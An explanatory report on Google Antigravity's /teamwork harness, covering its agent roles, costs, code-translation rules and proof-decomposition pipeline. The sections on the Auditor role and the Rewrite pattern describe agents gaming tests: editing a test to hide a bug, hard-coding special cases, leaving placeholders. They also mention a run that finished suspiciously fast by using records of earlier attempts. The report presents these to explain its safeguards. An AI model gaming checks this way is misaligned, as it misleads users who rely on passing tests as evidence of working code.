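# How Google Antigravity's /teamwork coordinates AI agents and checks their work

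## What is Antigravity's /teamwork, and what did Google announce?

Google Antigravity is a program for directing AI agents, most often to write software. One of its commands, /teamwork, assigns a team of agents to a single task that may take hours or days. Google's researchers have used it to prove open conjectures in mathematics and to translate large programs from one programming language into another. On 13 November 2026, Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, presented recent results in its *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*. The results come from mathematics, chemistry, systems software (operating systems and other programs that applications run on) and machine-learning engineering.

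In the basic design, several agents look for solutions separately, and then verifiers, which may be ordinary programs or other AI agents, try to show that those solutions are wrong. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, a report for the German trade site KIberblick, emphasizes that the checks determine which solutions work, regardless of whether an agent claims to have succeeded. Human experts direct the whole effort. Mirrokni writes that Google did all of the work it announced in November together with such experts.

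Antigravity is about a year old. TechBriefly's *Google launches Antigravity for Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reported the launch on 18 November 2025, and Google (2025) introduced the software to developers two days later. At launch, it had a code editor with built-in AI help and a "Manager Surface", where a programmer could start several agents, leave them to work in the background and check on them occasionally. The agents reported their work in what Google calls Artifacts, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, so that the programmer could check it without scrolling through a log of every action. The preview was free for individuals and ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

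The second half has since become the main product. Version 2.0, in May 2026, split Antigravity into a desktop app for managing agents, a separate editor and a command-line tool, according to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*. The desktop app has no code editor (Copes, 2026, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*). /teamwork goes further by letting the user hand over both the task and the job of managing the agents that do it.

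### The basic terms

Copes describes an agent as a language model running in a loop with tools. A model on its own can only answer with text, but the tools let an agent read and edit files, run commands in a terminal, search the web and operate a browser. The agent takes a step, gets the result back as text, and takes another step, until the task is done or it needs the user. The files are stored and the commands run on the user's computer, but the model runs elsewhere, so at each step Antigravity sends the relevant text and code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the user has picked a Claude model.

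A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of a job. A harness is the software around a model that determines which agents run, what information each one receives and what happens to their output. /teamwork is a harness that uses whichever Gemini model the user selects, so a better result can come from better organisation of the agents, a better model, or both.

One reason to use many agents is the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long task fills it quickly. When Google had a team of agents write a small operating system in May 2026, the agents took in more than 339 million tokens of input in total. If each subagent holds only its own part of the job, no single window has to hold everything. Cornelißen reports that /teamwork gives each agent only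 the files and tools its part requires, to keep the agents from losing track of the task over several days.

Two kinds of check appear repeatedly in Google's results: test suites and Lean proofs. A test suite is a set of small programs that run another program on known inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Lean is a programming language and proof checker for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. It can check only theorems and proofs written in its own language, and a person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the one mathematicians care about.

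### From preview to announcement

The command first appeared on 19 May 2026, under the name /teamwork-preview. Google (2026) released it together with the operating system, which its agents had built from a single prompt and which could run FreeDoom, a free version of the game Doom. Google said it released the command then because earlier models had needed a person nearby to nudge them along, while its Gemini 3.5 models were good enough to leave alone for longer. The harness used parts that any Antigravity user already had, including subagents that run in parallel and tasks that start on a schedule. Google's engineers added many thousands of lines of prompts, which define seven roles for the agents, from an orchestrator that divides up the work to an auditor that looks for cheating. Google aimed the result at work that is hard but well specified, and called the release a research preview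 with rough edges.

In an update on 31 August, Google (2026) described Teamwork, its name for the framework behind the command, as a way for teams of agents to collaborate, criticise one another's work and try again over hours or days. The model was now Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google listed as results seven solved problems from mathematics and theoretical computer science, a simulator of a computer processor, and speed improvements to existing open-source libraries.

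*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September, is the only detailed technical account of any part of the system. It describes a many-agent harness for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which Google had by then built into Teamwork as the Long Proof pattern. A pattern is a ready-made way of organising a team for one kind of task. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access to the model Gemini 4 Argon. Cornelißen reports that Argon did the work in two of the largest software projects in Mirrokni's post, both translations into the programming language Rust.

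Each of Google's three announcements came with a newer model: Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, 3.7 Flash in August, and 4 Argon in November. Google was also revising the harness during this time. The longer list of achievements in November is therefore weak evidence that the teamwork itself had improved, since a stronger model would probably have achieved more anyway.

Neither /teamwork nor /boost (a lighter loop of solving and checking, for everyday programming) was new when Cornelißen's report of 15 November presented them as new commands. /teamwork-preview had been out for six months. Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)*, a documentation page for version 2.11.0 of the app, has both commands in its menu. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's official notes, dates the much later version 2.21.1 to 7 October, so /boost was also available well before November.

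The command's name did change. The menu in Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* lists it as /teamwork, without "preview". That page documents a separate command, /swarm, released on 9 November, in which named agents divide a task among themselves and coordinate on a shared message board. Google seems to have dropped "preview" around then, within days of Mirrokni's post. The news in the post was a set of results, an offer of the tools to people outside Google, and a promise of more patterns.

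### Two meanings of "falsifier"

Google's researchers use the word "falsifier" for two different things, and it is easy to read one publication with the other's meaning in mind.

In the November post, by Cornelißen's account, a falsifier is an automatic check, such as a test suite, a simulator, Lean, or the processor counters that record how a program performs. These are all program checks, meaning that they run mechanically and no language model judges the result.

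Lin and colleagues use "falsifier" to mean an AI reviewer instructed to find faults in a candidate, not to improve it. A candidate is any proposed strategy, proof, section or program that the system has not yet accepted. The reviewer looks for counterexamples, circular reasoning, misused theorems, missing assumptions, and proofs of something slightly different from what the problem requires. It may propose an alternative solution only to help establish a fault. Stellar Colosseum can also use program checks when a problem allows them, but much of what it judges is mathematical argument in ordinary English, which test suites cannot check.

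The two kinds of falsifier, program checks and AI reviewers, deserve different amounts of trust. An agent cannot sway a program check with a confident explanation, but most program checks cover only what somebody thought to test, and software that passes every test can still fail on the next input. Lean is the exception, because a proof that it accepts does establish the formal theorem. An AI reviewer can examine much more, including a half-formed plan long before there is anything to run, but it can also overlook an error, and it may tend to miss the same things as the model that made the error. Lin and colleagues write that "failure to find a defect does not establish correctness", and that a clean record may only reflect weak tests.

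A claim that a result survived falsification could mean that Lean accepted a complete formal proof or that another copy of Gemini checked the argument and found no errors. "Verifier" is the safer general word for anything that checks a candidate, whether a program or an AI reviewer.

### Who can use it, and what it costs

In May, only subscribers to Google's $200-a-month AI Ultra plan could use the command, and only with Gemini models. Google warned that a couple of tasks would use up the plan's weekly quota, and that a complex first task might do so before it was finished. It advised subscribers to buy extra credits and to stay with Gemini 3.5 Flash if they wanted to avoid "a particularly hefty bill". A team that ran out of quota stopped where it was, and the user could buy more credits and tell it to continue.

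The team ran on the user's own machine, which had to stay awake the whole time. Antigravity has since added remote agents, which run conversations in the cloud. They finished rolling out on 9 November, according to Releasebot. It is unclear whether a /teamwork job can use them.

The operating system is the only project with a published price. Google put it at $916.92, at the rates it charges outside developers to use the model. This covered 15,314 model calls by 93 subagents and about 2.6 billion tokens, including the model's output and text it processed more than once. That is roughly 35 cents per million tokens, or six cents a call. The total is very little for a working operating system, though this was a bare one, of a kind that computer science students often build as an exercise. It would also pay for more than four and a half months of the Ultra plan, which makes the warning about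 quotas easy to understand.

The figure is a poor guide to what the November projects cost, because they included far larger pieces of software and at least two of them ran on Gemini 4 Argon. The operating system ran on a Flash model, from the cheaper line of the Gemini family. Cornelißen found no token counts or costs for any of the November projects. Without them, nobody outside Google can compare a /teamwork run with a team of human programmers, or with a single agent given the same amount of computing.

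Cornelißen reports that people outside Google can now use /teamwork and /boost with Gemini 4 models. Google did not say which subscription this requires, and Antigravity's pricing page did not mention either command. Antigravity itself is free with tight limits. Individuals get larger quotas through the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, and companies pay from $30 per user per month through Google Cloud. Under a separate offer, 10,000 university researchers can apply for six months of free access to the highest tier. Anyone can try Deep Review, a related tool that checks documents, twice a week for free.

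Google was releasing the patterns one at a time. Long Proof was part of Teamwork by September. In November, Rewrite, the pattern for translating large programs from one language to another, was still "soon to be available", and Google promised others over the following weeks. Outside users who read about the software translations in Mirrokni's post could therefore run /teamwork that day, but not yet with the pattern used for those translations.

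### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything public about /teamwork comes from Google, which sells it, and Google's own posts make up the largest part. The posts include many specific numbers, and the May post is fairly open about what its operating system lacks, but they are meant to show the product at its best. The August post ends by inviting readers to learn about "all the wins", but a list of wins doesn't show how many problems the agents tried and failed to solve.

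The Stellar Colosseum paper is much more detailed, with definitions, prompts and test scores. However, it covers only one of several patterns, and its experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a team running on Gemini 4 performs. All six authors, including Mirrokni, work at Google Research, so the paper is not an outside assessment either.

There are also papers on single results, such as the companion papers in which Google's researchers and their collaborators present new theorems. These are narrow, but unlike the announcements, they contain proofs that a mathematician can check without trusting anyone's account of how they were found. Lean files and changes to open-source libraries can be checked independently too, since anyone can run the code. The papers are less helpful for learning how a result was reached, such as how many attempts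 it took or how much of the decisive thinking came from a person.

There is little independent reporting. Cornelißen's article is useful for the details of the November post and for noting that Google gave no costs for the projects. It calls for some caution because of the mistake about the new commands, and because KIberblick says it used AI to write or edit the piece before an editor reviewed it.

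## How does a team of agents split up a software project?

In May, Google gave its fullest account of how /teamwork organises software work, describing the seven roles in the team that built the operating system. All the agents ran on the same model, so the difference between a manager and a programmer was in their instructions.

| Role | What it does | Limits that Google published |
|---|---|---|
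| Sentinel | Turns the user's request into clear requirements, starts the Orchestrator and supervises the run | Writes no code, analyses no logs, makes no technical decisions |
| Orchestrator | Breaks the requirements into milestones, starts other agents and combines their reports | Writes no code, runs no builds |
| Explorer | Studies the requirements and the logs of earlier work, then writes a strategy | Writes no code |
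| Worker | Writes the code, builds it (turns it into a program that runs) and tests it | None |
| Reviewer | Checks the Worker's changes for sound design, unusual cases and fit with the rest of the program | None, but works independently of the Worker |
| Critic | Tries to break the program and looks for behaviour that the existing tests miss | None |
| Auditor | Checks that the solution is genuine and not a fake that happens to pass the tests | None, but works independently |

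Google says little about why it divided the roles this way. One likely reason for separating planning from coding is that each agent's context window is limited. A Worker's window fills with compiler errors and test output, most of which matters only to the part it is writing. The Orchestrator gets reports instead, so it can keep track of the whole project for longer. The Sentinel handles even less technical detail, which should let it run longer than the agents below it.

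A separate agent, called a Reviewer, checks the code because the agent that wrote it still has its reasoning in context, and that reasoning is likely to influence how it reads the code. A Reviewer runs on the same model but starts without that history.

It is unclear whether the harness enforces the limits in the table or the prompts only state them. The harness could prevent a model from editing code by giving it no editor, but a model can disregard a prompt that tells it not to edit. Google says the agents obey the permissions the user has set for the project.

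### From the prompt to the final report

The operating system had to let a player control the game from the keyboard. Google hasn't published a record of the run, so the details in the following example are invented, but the order of events follows Google's description of the roles.

The user types a single prompt asking for an operating system that can run FreeDoom. The Sentinel turns this into a list of requirements, including keyboard control, and starts the Orchestrator, which divides the list into milestones. A keyboard driver is the code that turns signals from the keyboard into key presses a program can use. The driver needs a working kernel, the core of the operating system, so the Orchestrator puts it in a later milestone. When the project reaches that milestone, the Orchestrator starts an Explorer.

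The Explorer reads the requirement and the logs of the kernel work, then writes a strategy covering where the driver should pick up the signals and which function the game should call to find out which keys are down. The Orchestrator passes the strategy to a Worker, which writes the driver, builds the system and runs the tests. A Reviewer reads the new code and notices that the driver registers key presses but not releases, so the player would never stop walking. Meanwhile, a Critic simulates a dozen keys held down at once, and the driver crashes.

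Both reports go to the Orchestrator. It can send the driver back to a Worker or, if the whole approach looks wrong, ask an Explorer for a new strategy. Explorers read earlier logs, so a failed attempt can inform the next plan. Google doesn't say how many rounds a part may take or whether the Orchestrator can overrule a Reviewer.

When the Orchestrator concludes that every milestone is complete, an Auditor must examine the result before the Sentinel tells the user that the project is finished.

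### Keeping a run going for hours or days

Every subagent that the Orchestrator starts adds to what the Orchestrator has to keep track of, so in a long project its context window will eventually fill. Google's solution is to replace the Orchestrator when the number of subagents it has started reaches a limit. The Orchestrator writes the full state of the project to files, stops its background tasks and starts a successor with the same goals and permissions. The successor reads the files and continues the work, and the old Orchestrator shuts down. The number of subagents is only a rough guide to how full the window is, since some return much more text than others, but it is easy to track. Google hasn't published the limit.

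A common alternative is for an agent to summarise its own conversation when space runs short and continue from the summary. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), a commentary from a site that lists tools for AI agents, says that a handover through structured files is cleaner and loses none of the information in them. But the files contain only what the old Orchestrator wrote down. If it recorded a decision but not the reason for it, its successor may well undo the decision, as it might after a poor summary. Other agents can also read the files, an advantage over a summary. The files are probably also what allowed a team to resume after running out of quota.

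Subagents can also get stuck. One may enter an endless loop, hang while compiling, or wait for data that never arrives, which holds up the agents that need its work. To catch this, subagents record their work in progress files, and a scheduled job (a cron job) checks the time of the latest entries. If a file has gone too long without a new entry, the Sentinel shuts the agent down and restarts it. Setting the time limit takes judgement, because a short limit would shut down agents in the middle of a slow build and a long one would leave the team idle.

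This check cannot detect an agent that is busy but getting nowhere. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Desmack described what looks like an example. Desmack had asked the team to refactor (reorganise without changing the behaviour of) a program that runs language models across two kinds of processor. The agents produced about 50 files of briefings and progress notes in the project's directory, ran test suites repeatedly, second-guessed themselves, and made little headway. Ordinary Antigravity then completed the job from the same instructions. This is one user's experience with an early preview, so it can't show how often such runs fail. The notes and repeated tests are part of how the team is supposed to work, but on this job they seem to have taken more effort than they were worth.

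### Giving each agent only what it needs

Cornelißen reports that each agent in the November version has narrow access to files and tools. This saves context and limits what an agent can damage. For example, an agent that has only the keyboard driver's files cannot break the file system while trying to fix a bug.

The parts of a project have to fit together even when no agent has seen all of them. Seroter, in *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app*, shows one way to manage this on a small scale, using Antigravity's ordinary subagents and not /teamwork. To build a hotel-booking site, an "Engineering Manager" agent first wrote the design into a shared file. Three more agents then started in parallel: one built the server, one built the web pages, and one added a test plan to the same file for the server agent to turn into tests. The server and web-page agents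 could work separately because the shared design specified how their parts would communicate. The app was running after ninety seconds. Seroter's reasons for dividing the work this way are that each agent can change less, each processes fewer tokens, and parallel work is faster. Seroter also acknowledges a drawback, which is that somebody has to assign and review all that work.

Tightly coupled code is harder to divide because a change to one part forces changes in others. An agent with a narrow view keeps working from information that another agent has just made obsolete. According to Cornelißen, Google looked at old runs while developing /boost and found that a sequence of writing and revising steps worked better on such code than parallel agents did. This fits Desmack's experience, if that program was tightly coupled. Google's documentation for version 2.11.0 had described /boost as having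 three phases: planning, parallel execution and checking, and combining the results.

### The operating system in numbers

The agents built the operating system's kernel, process and memory management, file system, and video and keyboard drivers with no human corrections along the way. Google writes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro could not do this.

The 93 subagents made 15,314 model calls and cost $916.92, an average of 165 calls and just under $10 each. Google hasn't broken these figures down by role. A Worker writing the file system may have needed many hundreds of calls, while a Reviewer looking at one small change may have needed only a few.

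A typical call probably involved well over 100,000 tokens of context, even with the job split among 93 agents. mcp.directory divides the 339 million input tokens by the number of calls, gets about 22,000, and concludes that the contexts were medium-sized. This is probably a large underestimate. An agent's later calls include the conversation so far, but the provider can store text that the model has already processed and count it separately, as cache reads. Google's 339 million excludes cache reads. The total of more than 2.6 billion tokens includes them and comes to about 170,000 per call. Some of that is the model's own output and reasoning, but a model seldom writes more than a few thousand tokens in one step. With contexts this large, the Orchestrator would have risked running out of room without some form of handover.

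Google said the run took 12 hours, in a post on X that mcp.directory quotes. The run's 15,314 calls therefore started an average of 2.8 seconds apart. That doesn't show how long each call took, so the calls may have overlapped. If each took 30 seconds, about 11 would have been in progress at any moment. mcp.directory treats the gap, rounded to three seconds, as the length of a call, and so concludes that the agents must mostly have taken turns. Google's post mentions "93 parallel sub-agents", which is most likely the total for the run. Google hasn't said how many worked at once.

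The result was a working system with large gaps. It had no support for:

- floating-point arithmetic, which programs use for calculations with fractions;
- hardware acceleration, such as passing graphics work to a specialised chip;
- complex multithreading, where one program does several things at the same time;
- sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't harm the rest of the system;
- just-in-time compilation, which web browsers use to run the code in web pages quickly;
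- complex audio and video decoding.

Google adds that other components were missing and that the code was not as good as experienced developers would write. Doom dates from 1993 and does its arithmetic with whole numbers, so it was an easy test that runs well without most of the items on this list.

The $916.92 covers one successful run. It excludes the time Google's engineers spent writing the prompts and the cost of earlier runs, including one in which the agents finished suspiciously fast because they had found records of previous attempts. A user who runs the command today doesn't have to write those prompts, but may still have to pay for more than one attempt.

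### Translating a program one module at a time

The operating-system team had a prompt and no existing program to compare its work with. Translating a program into another programming language is easier to check, because the original shows what the new version should do. Cornelißen describes two rules in the Rewrite pattern, which Google made for such translations. The agents translate a module (a self-contained part of the program) only after the new language's compiler accepts the modules it depends on. They must also test the translation against the original test suite, which they may not change.

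Take an invented example, a program for a bicycle-hire shop that is moving from C++ to Rust. It has four modules:

| Module | What it does | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Works out the number of days between two dates | Nothing |
| Customers | Stores names and addresses | Nothing |
| Rentals | Records who has which bicycle, and for how long | Dates, Customers |
| Invoices | Calculates what each customer owes | Rentals |

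Two agents can translate Dates and Customers at the same time. Rentals has to wait until both compile, and Invoices has to wait for Rentals.

Suppose an agent started with Invoices anyway. It would need to know how long each customer kept a bicycle, but the Rust code for that would not exist yet. The easiest solution would be a placeholder that always returns "one day". The module would compile, and the invoices for one-day rentals would be correct, but if nobody replaced the placeholder, the shop would undercharge for every longer rental. The ordering rule means the real code is written first, so the agent doesn't need a placeholder.

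The rule about tests is meant to stop agents from changing a test to hide a bug. Suppose one of the original tests checks a rental from 28 February to 1 March 2024 and expects two days, because 2024 was a leap year, but the new Dates module returns one. An agent could make the test pass by fixing the module or by editing the test to expect one day, and the rule forbids the second.

An agent could still write a special case that returns two for exactly those dates. Neither rule forbids that, and in the May design the Auditor's job was to look for such tricks. The ordering rule is also weak, because code that compiles can be wrong. In Cornelißen's account, work on Rentals may begin as soon as Dates compiles, so an agent could build Rentals on a faulty Dates module and discover the fault only later. It is also unclear how the pattern handles two modules that depend on each other, as often happens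 in old programs. Neither can go first, so an agent would presumably have to translate them together or remove the circular dependency beforehand.

### How much of the May design is still in use

Cornelißen's report supports some of this for the November version: parallel agents, separate checks that determine what works, limited access to files and tools, and the two Rewrite rules. In August, Google still described agents criticising one another's work, so some division between producing and checking has survived.

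Neither Google's August update nor Cornelißen names any of the seven roles or mentions the handover between Orchestrators, the job that restarts stuck agents or the compulsory final audit. Google has probably kept these mechanisms or replaced them with something similar, because any run lasting several days has to deal with full context windows and stuck agents. It is less certain that Google has kept the same roles. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* refers to "multiagent systems" in the plural, and a pattern for translating code may well need different roles from one for writing proofs. In May, Google wondered whether smarter models would force it to rethink the whole orchestration.

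Google is also trying other arrangements. In the May version of /teamwork, the Orchestrator assigned the work and collected the reports. Google says the agents in its newer /swarm command instead coordinate through their message board, and a verifier checks their work. Because /swarm is a separate command, its design doesn't show how /teamwork operates now.

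## How does it split up a mathematical proof?

Google's Long Proof pattern puts a lot of work into finding a plan before it divides up the proof. Agents translating a program can look at the original to see what each part should do, but agents trying to prove an open conjecture have no original to consult and may not know at first what the parts are.

Lin and colleagues built the underlying harness, Stellar Colosseum, to deal with four difficulties. First, a problem can be precise while the route to a proof is unclear, and a promising route stays doubtful until someone has tested its central claims. Second, a proof may have several hard parts that affect one another, so that solving one exposes the next or changes what must be proved in the others. Third, proofs can be long. The harness has produced drafts of 46 and 75 pages, far more than a model can usually write in one response, and over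 that length definitions drift and one unsupported step can undermine everything built on it. Fourth, most attempts fail, but marking a failed attempt only as "wrong" would lose any counterexample or lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one) that the next attempt could use.

The harness works through these stages:

| Stage | What it produces | If the result isn't good enough |
|---|---|---|
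| Strategy exploration | A short description of one way to prove the theorem | Another round of exploration |
| Readiness gate | A decision on whether to divide the work | Back to exploration |
| Decomposition | An empty document with a task for each section | Agents compare and combine several versions |
| Solving and local review | The text of each section | Another attempt at the same section |
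| Assembly and global verification | A complete proof and a verdict on it | Revision, or back to exploration |

A classical theorem can serve as an example, although it is far too easy to need this process. The theorem is that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For instance, 5 = 1 + 4, 13 = 4 + 9 and 17 = 1 + 16.

### Choosing a route

Several explorer agents work separately, and each writes a strategy card. The card restates the problem exactly, gives the central idea and identifies the first serious obstacle. It must have one main route and at most two backups, which must be genuinely different from the main route.

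For a prime *p* in the example, the main route could be:

1. Find a number *x* for which *x*² + 1 is a multiple of *p*. If *p* is 13, then 8 works, because 65 is five times 13.
2. Use a counting argument to find two whole numbers *a* and *b*, not both zero and each smaller than √*p* (ignoring minus signs), for which *a* − *xb* is a multiple of *p*. With 13 and 8, the numbers 3 and 2 work, because 3 − 16 = −13.
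3. Show that *a*² + *b*² must then be a multiple of *p* as well. It is more than 0 and less than 2*p*, so it can only be *p* itself. Sure enough, 9 + 4 = 13.

A backup might factorise *p* with complex numbers, which is a different idea and not a variation on the same one.

The card also separates what the explorer has proved from what it is guessing, and lists every doubt that could block the proof as an "obligation". If the route depends on a test, the card must include a way to continue the proof if the test succeeds and a way to build a counterexample if it fails. Explorers must keep a route to proving the statement until they have a solid refutation. This should keep them from giving up too early, but it could waste several rounds on a false conjecture.

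Reviewers then criticize the cards, and other agents combine cards and criticisms into a new card, which also has one main route. Exploration uses more computing than any other stage. On some open problems, Lin and colleagues started it with slightly more than 100 candidates, compared with 16 for each task in the later stages.

### The readiness gate

The readiness gate is an agent that decides whether a strategy is concrete enough to divide. Its instructions tell it not to solve the problem or repair the strategy. A strategy passes if:

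- its central idea is stable;
- the claims that are still open are precise enough to assign to particular sections;
- no remaining gap is likely to change what the proof has to show or how its parts fit together.

The proof's hardest lemma may still be open, as long as the card includes the lemma's exact statement, its purpose and a plausible way to prove or check it.

A strategy with open obligations can therefore go ahead if all of them are minor. An obligation is minor if the route is stable and there is a concrete way to settle it. The plan must give each minor obligation an explicit section of the proof. An obligation is major if settling it could change the route, the target or the central idea, or if there is no clear way to repair the gap. A strategy with any major obligation goes back to exploration.

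In the example, proving that *x* exists would be a minor obligation. The whole proof depends on it, but the claim is exact, its place in the argument is clear, and there are known ways to prove it. A strategy of working upwards from each prime to the next would leave a major obligation, because there is no obvious way to get from 13 = 4 + 9 to 17 = 1 + 16, and writing up the other sections first would not help to find one.

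The gate comes before decomposition because decomposition fixes what each section must prove. The harness then makes many model calls for every section, with agents writing candidates, criticising them and merging them. If the central idea fails after that, much of the finished text may prove results that are no longer needed. The later stages can also do little to fix a bad plan, since a retry keeps the section's task and a revision may not introduce a new strategy.

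At the gate, a language model judges an unfinished argument, so it can pass a route with a hidden flaw or send back one that would have worked. Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison of the harness with and without the gate, so it's unclear how much the gate contributes.

### Dividing the proof into sections

A decomposer agent turns the approved strategy into a skeleton, which is a document with a title, an abstract describing the plan, and one section for each subproblem. Each section starts with a short outline and a placeholder for the text. The decomposer also writes the dependency graph by listing which earlier subproblems each subproblem may use.

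The two-squares proof would have three sections, one for each step of the route. Section 1 finds *x*. Section 2 finds *a* and *b* with a counting argument that works for any *x*, so two groups of agents could write sections 1 and 2 at the same time. Section 3 needs the results of both.

Each subproblem can depend only on earlier ones, so the graph can't contain a loop. Two modules of a working program may depend on each other, but in a proof that would be circular reasoning.

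The decomposer's instructions call for a short list of substantial subproblems, with no tiny bookkeeping steps. More sections would allow more parallel work, but would also create more places where one section's assumptions have to match another's conclusions. The decomposer must also explicitly address any claim that a reviewer has challenged and nobody has settled. It can give the claim its own section, weaken it, or plan the proof so that it isn't needed.

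### Writing and checking each section

Work on a section can start once all the sections it depends on are complete. Its solvers receive the task and the relevant finished text. Each solver writes the full section and states exactly what the section establishes, which important claims it relies on and what remains unproved. The solver then marks the section as solved, partial or blocked. A solver may cite a calculation as evidence only if a program has carried it out.

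A local reviewer compares the result with the assigned task and classifies it as ready, conditional or rejected. Conditional means the section makes useful progress but leaves a specific gap. In section 2 of the example, a solver might forget to show that *a* and *b* are not both zero. If both were zero, they would meet every other requirement but prove nothing, because 0² + 0² is a multiple of every prime. The harness would run the same subproblem again, give the solvers the failed text and the criticism, and leave section 1 unchanged.

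This saves work and stops agents from rewriting good material whenever something else goes wrong. Lin and colleagues don't say how many retries a section can have. The agent that checks the whole proof is told to look for conditional claims that the document treats as established, so some gaps apparently remain after the retries.

Each time the harness accepts a section, it replaces that section's placeholder with the text, so the skeleton gradually becomes the complete proof.

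### Checking and revising the whole proof

A proof can be wrong even if each section is sound on its own. Two sections may use the same symbol for different things, or the last may prove something slightly different from the original problem. A global verifier therefore reads the complete document and compares it with the original problem, with access to the local reviews. It has to read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap early, so that one round of feedback can cover every serious fault.

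The verifier names the section or claim where each fault occurs. If one section misuses a result from another, the verifier names both, since either might need to change. In the two-squares proof, section 1 might prove *x* only for primes above 100, while section 3 uses it for smaller primes too. An agent could extend section 1 to cover the smaller primes or add a separate argument for them to section 3.

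If the strategy still looks workable, the harness revises the draft. The published prompts, which Lin and colleagues shortened, keep these revisions conservative. An agent working on the outline may rewrite summaries, slightly adjust section titles and tasks, and delete redundant or harmful sections. It may not add or reorder sections. An agent working on a section must fix every fault that affects it and leave correct material alone. The global verifier then rereads the entire proof, because a repair in one place may have changed what another section needs.

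If the faults undermine the central idea, the harness goes back to exploration. Lin and colleagues give no exact rule for deciding when faults are that serious. If agents misjudge this, they could spend many rounds patching a hopeless argument, or abandon a good one over a fault that rewriting a section would have fixed.

### What later attempts can learn from earlier ones

A new round receives the latest draft in full, with the verifier's criticism attached. But the draft follows only one route, and by then the agents may have proposed and discarded many others. An agent called a knowledge curator reads the proposals and criticisms and saves what might be useful in a shared knowledge directory. It has four kinds of entry:

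- **Theorems and lemmas**, with their assumptions, supporting arguments and possible uses.
- **Failed approaches**, with the exact point of failure and the conditions under which a variant might still work.
- **References** to published work, including the statements and assumptions that matter for the problem.
- **Observations**, such as a pattern in computed examples, with the evidence for them and what they imply for later work.

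For the two-squares theorem, an entry under failed approaches might record that induction from one prime to the next failed because knowing the squares that sum to 13 didn't help find the squares that sum to 17. That is more useful to an explorer than "induction failed", which might lead it to avoid every kind of induction.

All later agents can consult the directory. Lin and colleagues say that on a geometry problem that took 15 rounds of exploration, this accumulated knowledge carried partial results, objections and failures from one round to the next.

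The directory could also spread mistakes. Entries keep their sources and caveats, but the curator works from proposals and criticisms, so a "lemma" in the directory may rest on an argument that no one has fully checked. Lin and colleagues mention another research system, Danus, which adds claims to its shared store after a verifier approves them. That should let fewer errors in, but it also leaves out half-proved ideas that might have been worth developing.

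### An example: Codeforces problem 2084F

The harness can also divide up an algorithm. Lin and colleagues tried it on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, and published the dependency graph for problem 2084F.

The problem starts with a list of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, in any order. A move shifts one number left past one or more numbers, all larger than it. A second list has some numbers filled in and some blanks. The program must fill in the blanks so that at most *n* moves turn the first list into the second, or report that this is impossible.

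For example, the first list might be 3, 1, 4, 2 and the second might be blank, blank, 4, blank. The missing numbers are 1, 2 and 3.

The decomposer divided the problem into five nodes. The titles and dependencies below come from Lin and colleagues, who don't print the nodes' contents. The task given for each node is the most likely interpretation of its title for this problem.

| Node | Title | Likely task | Depends on |
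|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equivalence of Reachability to Inversion Subset | Find a simple test for whether the moves can produce a given list | Nothing |
| 2 | DAG Bounds Propagation using Fenwick Trees | Work out the earliest and latest place for each missing number | 1 |
| 3 | EDF Scheduling of Missing Elements | Put the missing numbers in the blanks | 2 |
| 4 | Global Verification via Fenwick Trees | Check the completed list | 3 |
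| 5 | C++ Implementation | Write the program | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

**Node 1** replaces a question about sequences of moves with one about order. A move only carries a smaller number left past larger ones, so if a smaller number comes before a larger one in the first list, it must in the second too. In the example, 3 must stay before 4, and 1 before both 4 and 2. An inversion is a pair with the larger number first, and moves can remove inversions but never create them.

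The node must also prove the converse, that any list with no new inversions is reachable within *n* moves. One way is to bring the second list's first number to the front, then put its second number behind that, and so on. Each move is legal because the number being moved jumps over only larger numbers. If it jumped over a smaller one, the second list would contain a new inversion.

**Node 2** turns these rules into limits on where each missing number can go. The 4 is in third place, so 1 and 3 must go in the first two places, while 2 can go in any blank. The contest allows lists of 500,000 numbers, so comparing every pair would take about 125 billion comparisons. A Fenwick tree avoids this by storing running totals, maximums or minimums in a way that lets a program update and look them up quickly.

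**Node 3** fills the blanks from left to right. "EDF" stands for earliest deadline first, a scheduling rule. A number's deadline is the last place it can go, and each blank gets the available number with the earliest deadline. The deadline for both 1 and 3 is second place, so they go before 2. If ties go to the smaller number, the completed list is 1, 3, 4, 2, which a single move produces from the first list. Using the smallest missing number each time would give 1, 2, 4, 3, which wrongly puts 4 before 3.

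**Node 4** checks the completed list against the rule from node 1. This check is part of the algorithm and is separate from the harness's global verifier. It is needed because two of the numbers already in place may be in a forbidden order, and then no way of filling the blanks can work.

**Node 5** writes all this as one C++ program. At this stage the harness can compile the program and run it on sample inputs, then use any failures to guide revisions.

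The graph divides the argument rather than the software. The decomposer put Fenwick trees in two different nodes because they help establish two different things, whereas a programmer might have asked one agent to write a Fenwick tree and another to write the scheduler. The nodes form a chain, so agents can work on only one node at a time, though several agents can attempt its task in parallel. Dividing this problem helped because agents could settle the reasoning one step at a time before anyone wrote the program.

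### When the division is at fault

When agents retry a section, they attempt the same task with the same dependencies. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated failure may mean the decomposer drew the section's boundaries badly. The section may combine several separate claims, need an intermediate result that has no section of its own, or fit poorly with its neighbours.

Node 3 of the Codeforces problem could fail in this way. It has to show that the scheduling rule finds a place for every missing number whenever that is possible, and that it keeps those numbers in the right order. If the solvers kept proving one claim and neglecting the other, the obvious fix would be to split the node in two, but a retry can't do that. The published instructions for revising an outline don't allow new sections either. The agents would have to fit both proofs into one section or wait for a later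 round to divide the problem again.

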